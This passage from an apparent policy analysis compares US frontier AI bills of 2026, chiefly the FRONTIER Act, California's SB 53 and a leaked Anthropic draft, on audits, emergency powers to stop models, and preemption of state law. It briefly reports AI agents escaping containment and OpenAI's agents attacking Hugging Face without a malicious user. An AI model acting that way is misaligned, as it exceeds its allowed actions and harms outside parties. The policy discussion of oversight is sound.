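Culture assessments resemble California's rule for refineries, which has produced no measured result so far. Kierans and colleagues give a reason to want them anyway, citing research that found formal compliance had hidden the "strategic overlooking" of inconvenient facts in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. But their remedy relies heavily on more documents, such as templates and records of how a company weighed its risks, and a company can leave inconvenient facts out of those too.

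The FRONTIER Act is more limited. Its annual auditors would examine whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority to carry it out. An auditor could test this by looking for cases in which those staff delayed a release or stopped a test, and asking what happened next.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw a more optimistic lesson from aviation and nuclear power. They think industry groups were key to improving safety in both industries and that similar groups could help with AI. That is plausible, but airlines and nuclear plants cooperated under strict government oversight.

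### The federal bills of 2026

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would have required large developers to hire licensed verifiers, whereas the July bill requires only the very largest to do so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with stronger federal powers and less effect on state law would be an excellent first step.

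In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim describe how it differs from the FRONTIER Act:

| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside checks | None required | Annual audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Evaluators that register but certify themselves |
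| Can officials set stricter standards? | No | Yes | No |
| Who can stop a dangerous model? | No specific power | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| State laws on catastrophic AI risk | – | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden; states also could not suspend a model over such risks |

Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who predicts that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Coglianese and Lazer had the same worry about private auditors in general. Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but the evaluator would still know that it might lose next year's contract if its report was harsh.

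The court requirement has a reasonable purpose, since an official could misuse a power to stop models. Hashim thinks Anthropic wants protection from a government that has already targeted it. But the draft would require the court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, and does not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. British safety inspectors, by contrast, can stop dangerous work without going to court first.

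The FRONTIER Act offers a compromise. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A developer that defied an order could be fined $10 million a day, compared with $1 million a day for most other violations. Anthropic's revenue was about $55 million a day in early 2026, so the smaller fine would be less than 2 percent of its daily revenue and the larger about 18 percent.

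Hashim also says Anthropic's draft improves on the FRONTIER Act, including through good provisions on security and on handling models that escape containment. These provisions concern the type of failure that occurred in July. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson calling the draft's contents "sensible policies". Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

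The FRONTIER Act would override most of what SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require, but it would preserve state laws that apply to businesses generally. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on two of these general laws, so the Act would affect it less than one might expect.

None of these proposals has become law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and the House does not appear to have voted on it by early December. Saxena (2026) found in September that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Two Democrats and a Republican have since published an outline for another AI safety bill (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

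### Too early, too burdensome or too weak

Some opponents would rather punish people who misuse AI, since most malicious uses are already illegal. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replies that developers also have a role in preventing major harm to outsiders. The attack on Hugging Face strengthens this reply because it involved no malicious user.

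A better reason to wait is that nobody has shown that management mandates prevent disasters. But waiting is unlikely to settle the question, because disasters are rare and there are only a few leading AI developers to compare. Legislators could learn sooner from more frequent events, such as containment failures in tests, and from how long developers take to fix them.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* acknowledges another objection, that overly strict British rules could deny people the benefits of AI without reducing global risks much. This objection is weaker in the United States because many of the leading developers are based there. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements.

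Small firms have long struggled with safety management duties, but the FRONTIER Act would spare them most of the work. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin says the Act covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. A smaller developer that trained a model above the computing threshold would still have to disclose incidents and publish a report on the model, but if it could pay for that much computing power, it could probably afford to write the report.

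Other critics think such laws demand too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 would be inadequate as a national standard because it has no system of verification, no minimum standard, no way to update its requirements and no emergency power. The FRONTIER Act addresses all four weaknesses, at least on paper, but it still would not require companies to get official approval before training or releasing a model. Its emergency power also depends on someone recognising an imminent catastrophe in time, which may be difficult, given that OpenAI learned of its agents' attack from the victim.

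Legislators may not be willing to require much more than AI companies already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Such a law can stop careful companies from abandoning their practices and make careless ones catch up, but it gives the leading companies little reason to improve.

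The Institute for Security and Technology would add liability for severe harm, without a general exemption for companies that follow the rules. That would give developers a reason to take precautions that auditors had not thought to ask about. Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can pay only what its assets and insurance cover. American law has long capped what nuclear operators must pay after an accident, but as Kierans and colleagues note, the cap does not limit the harm itself.
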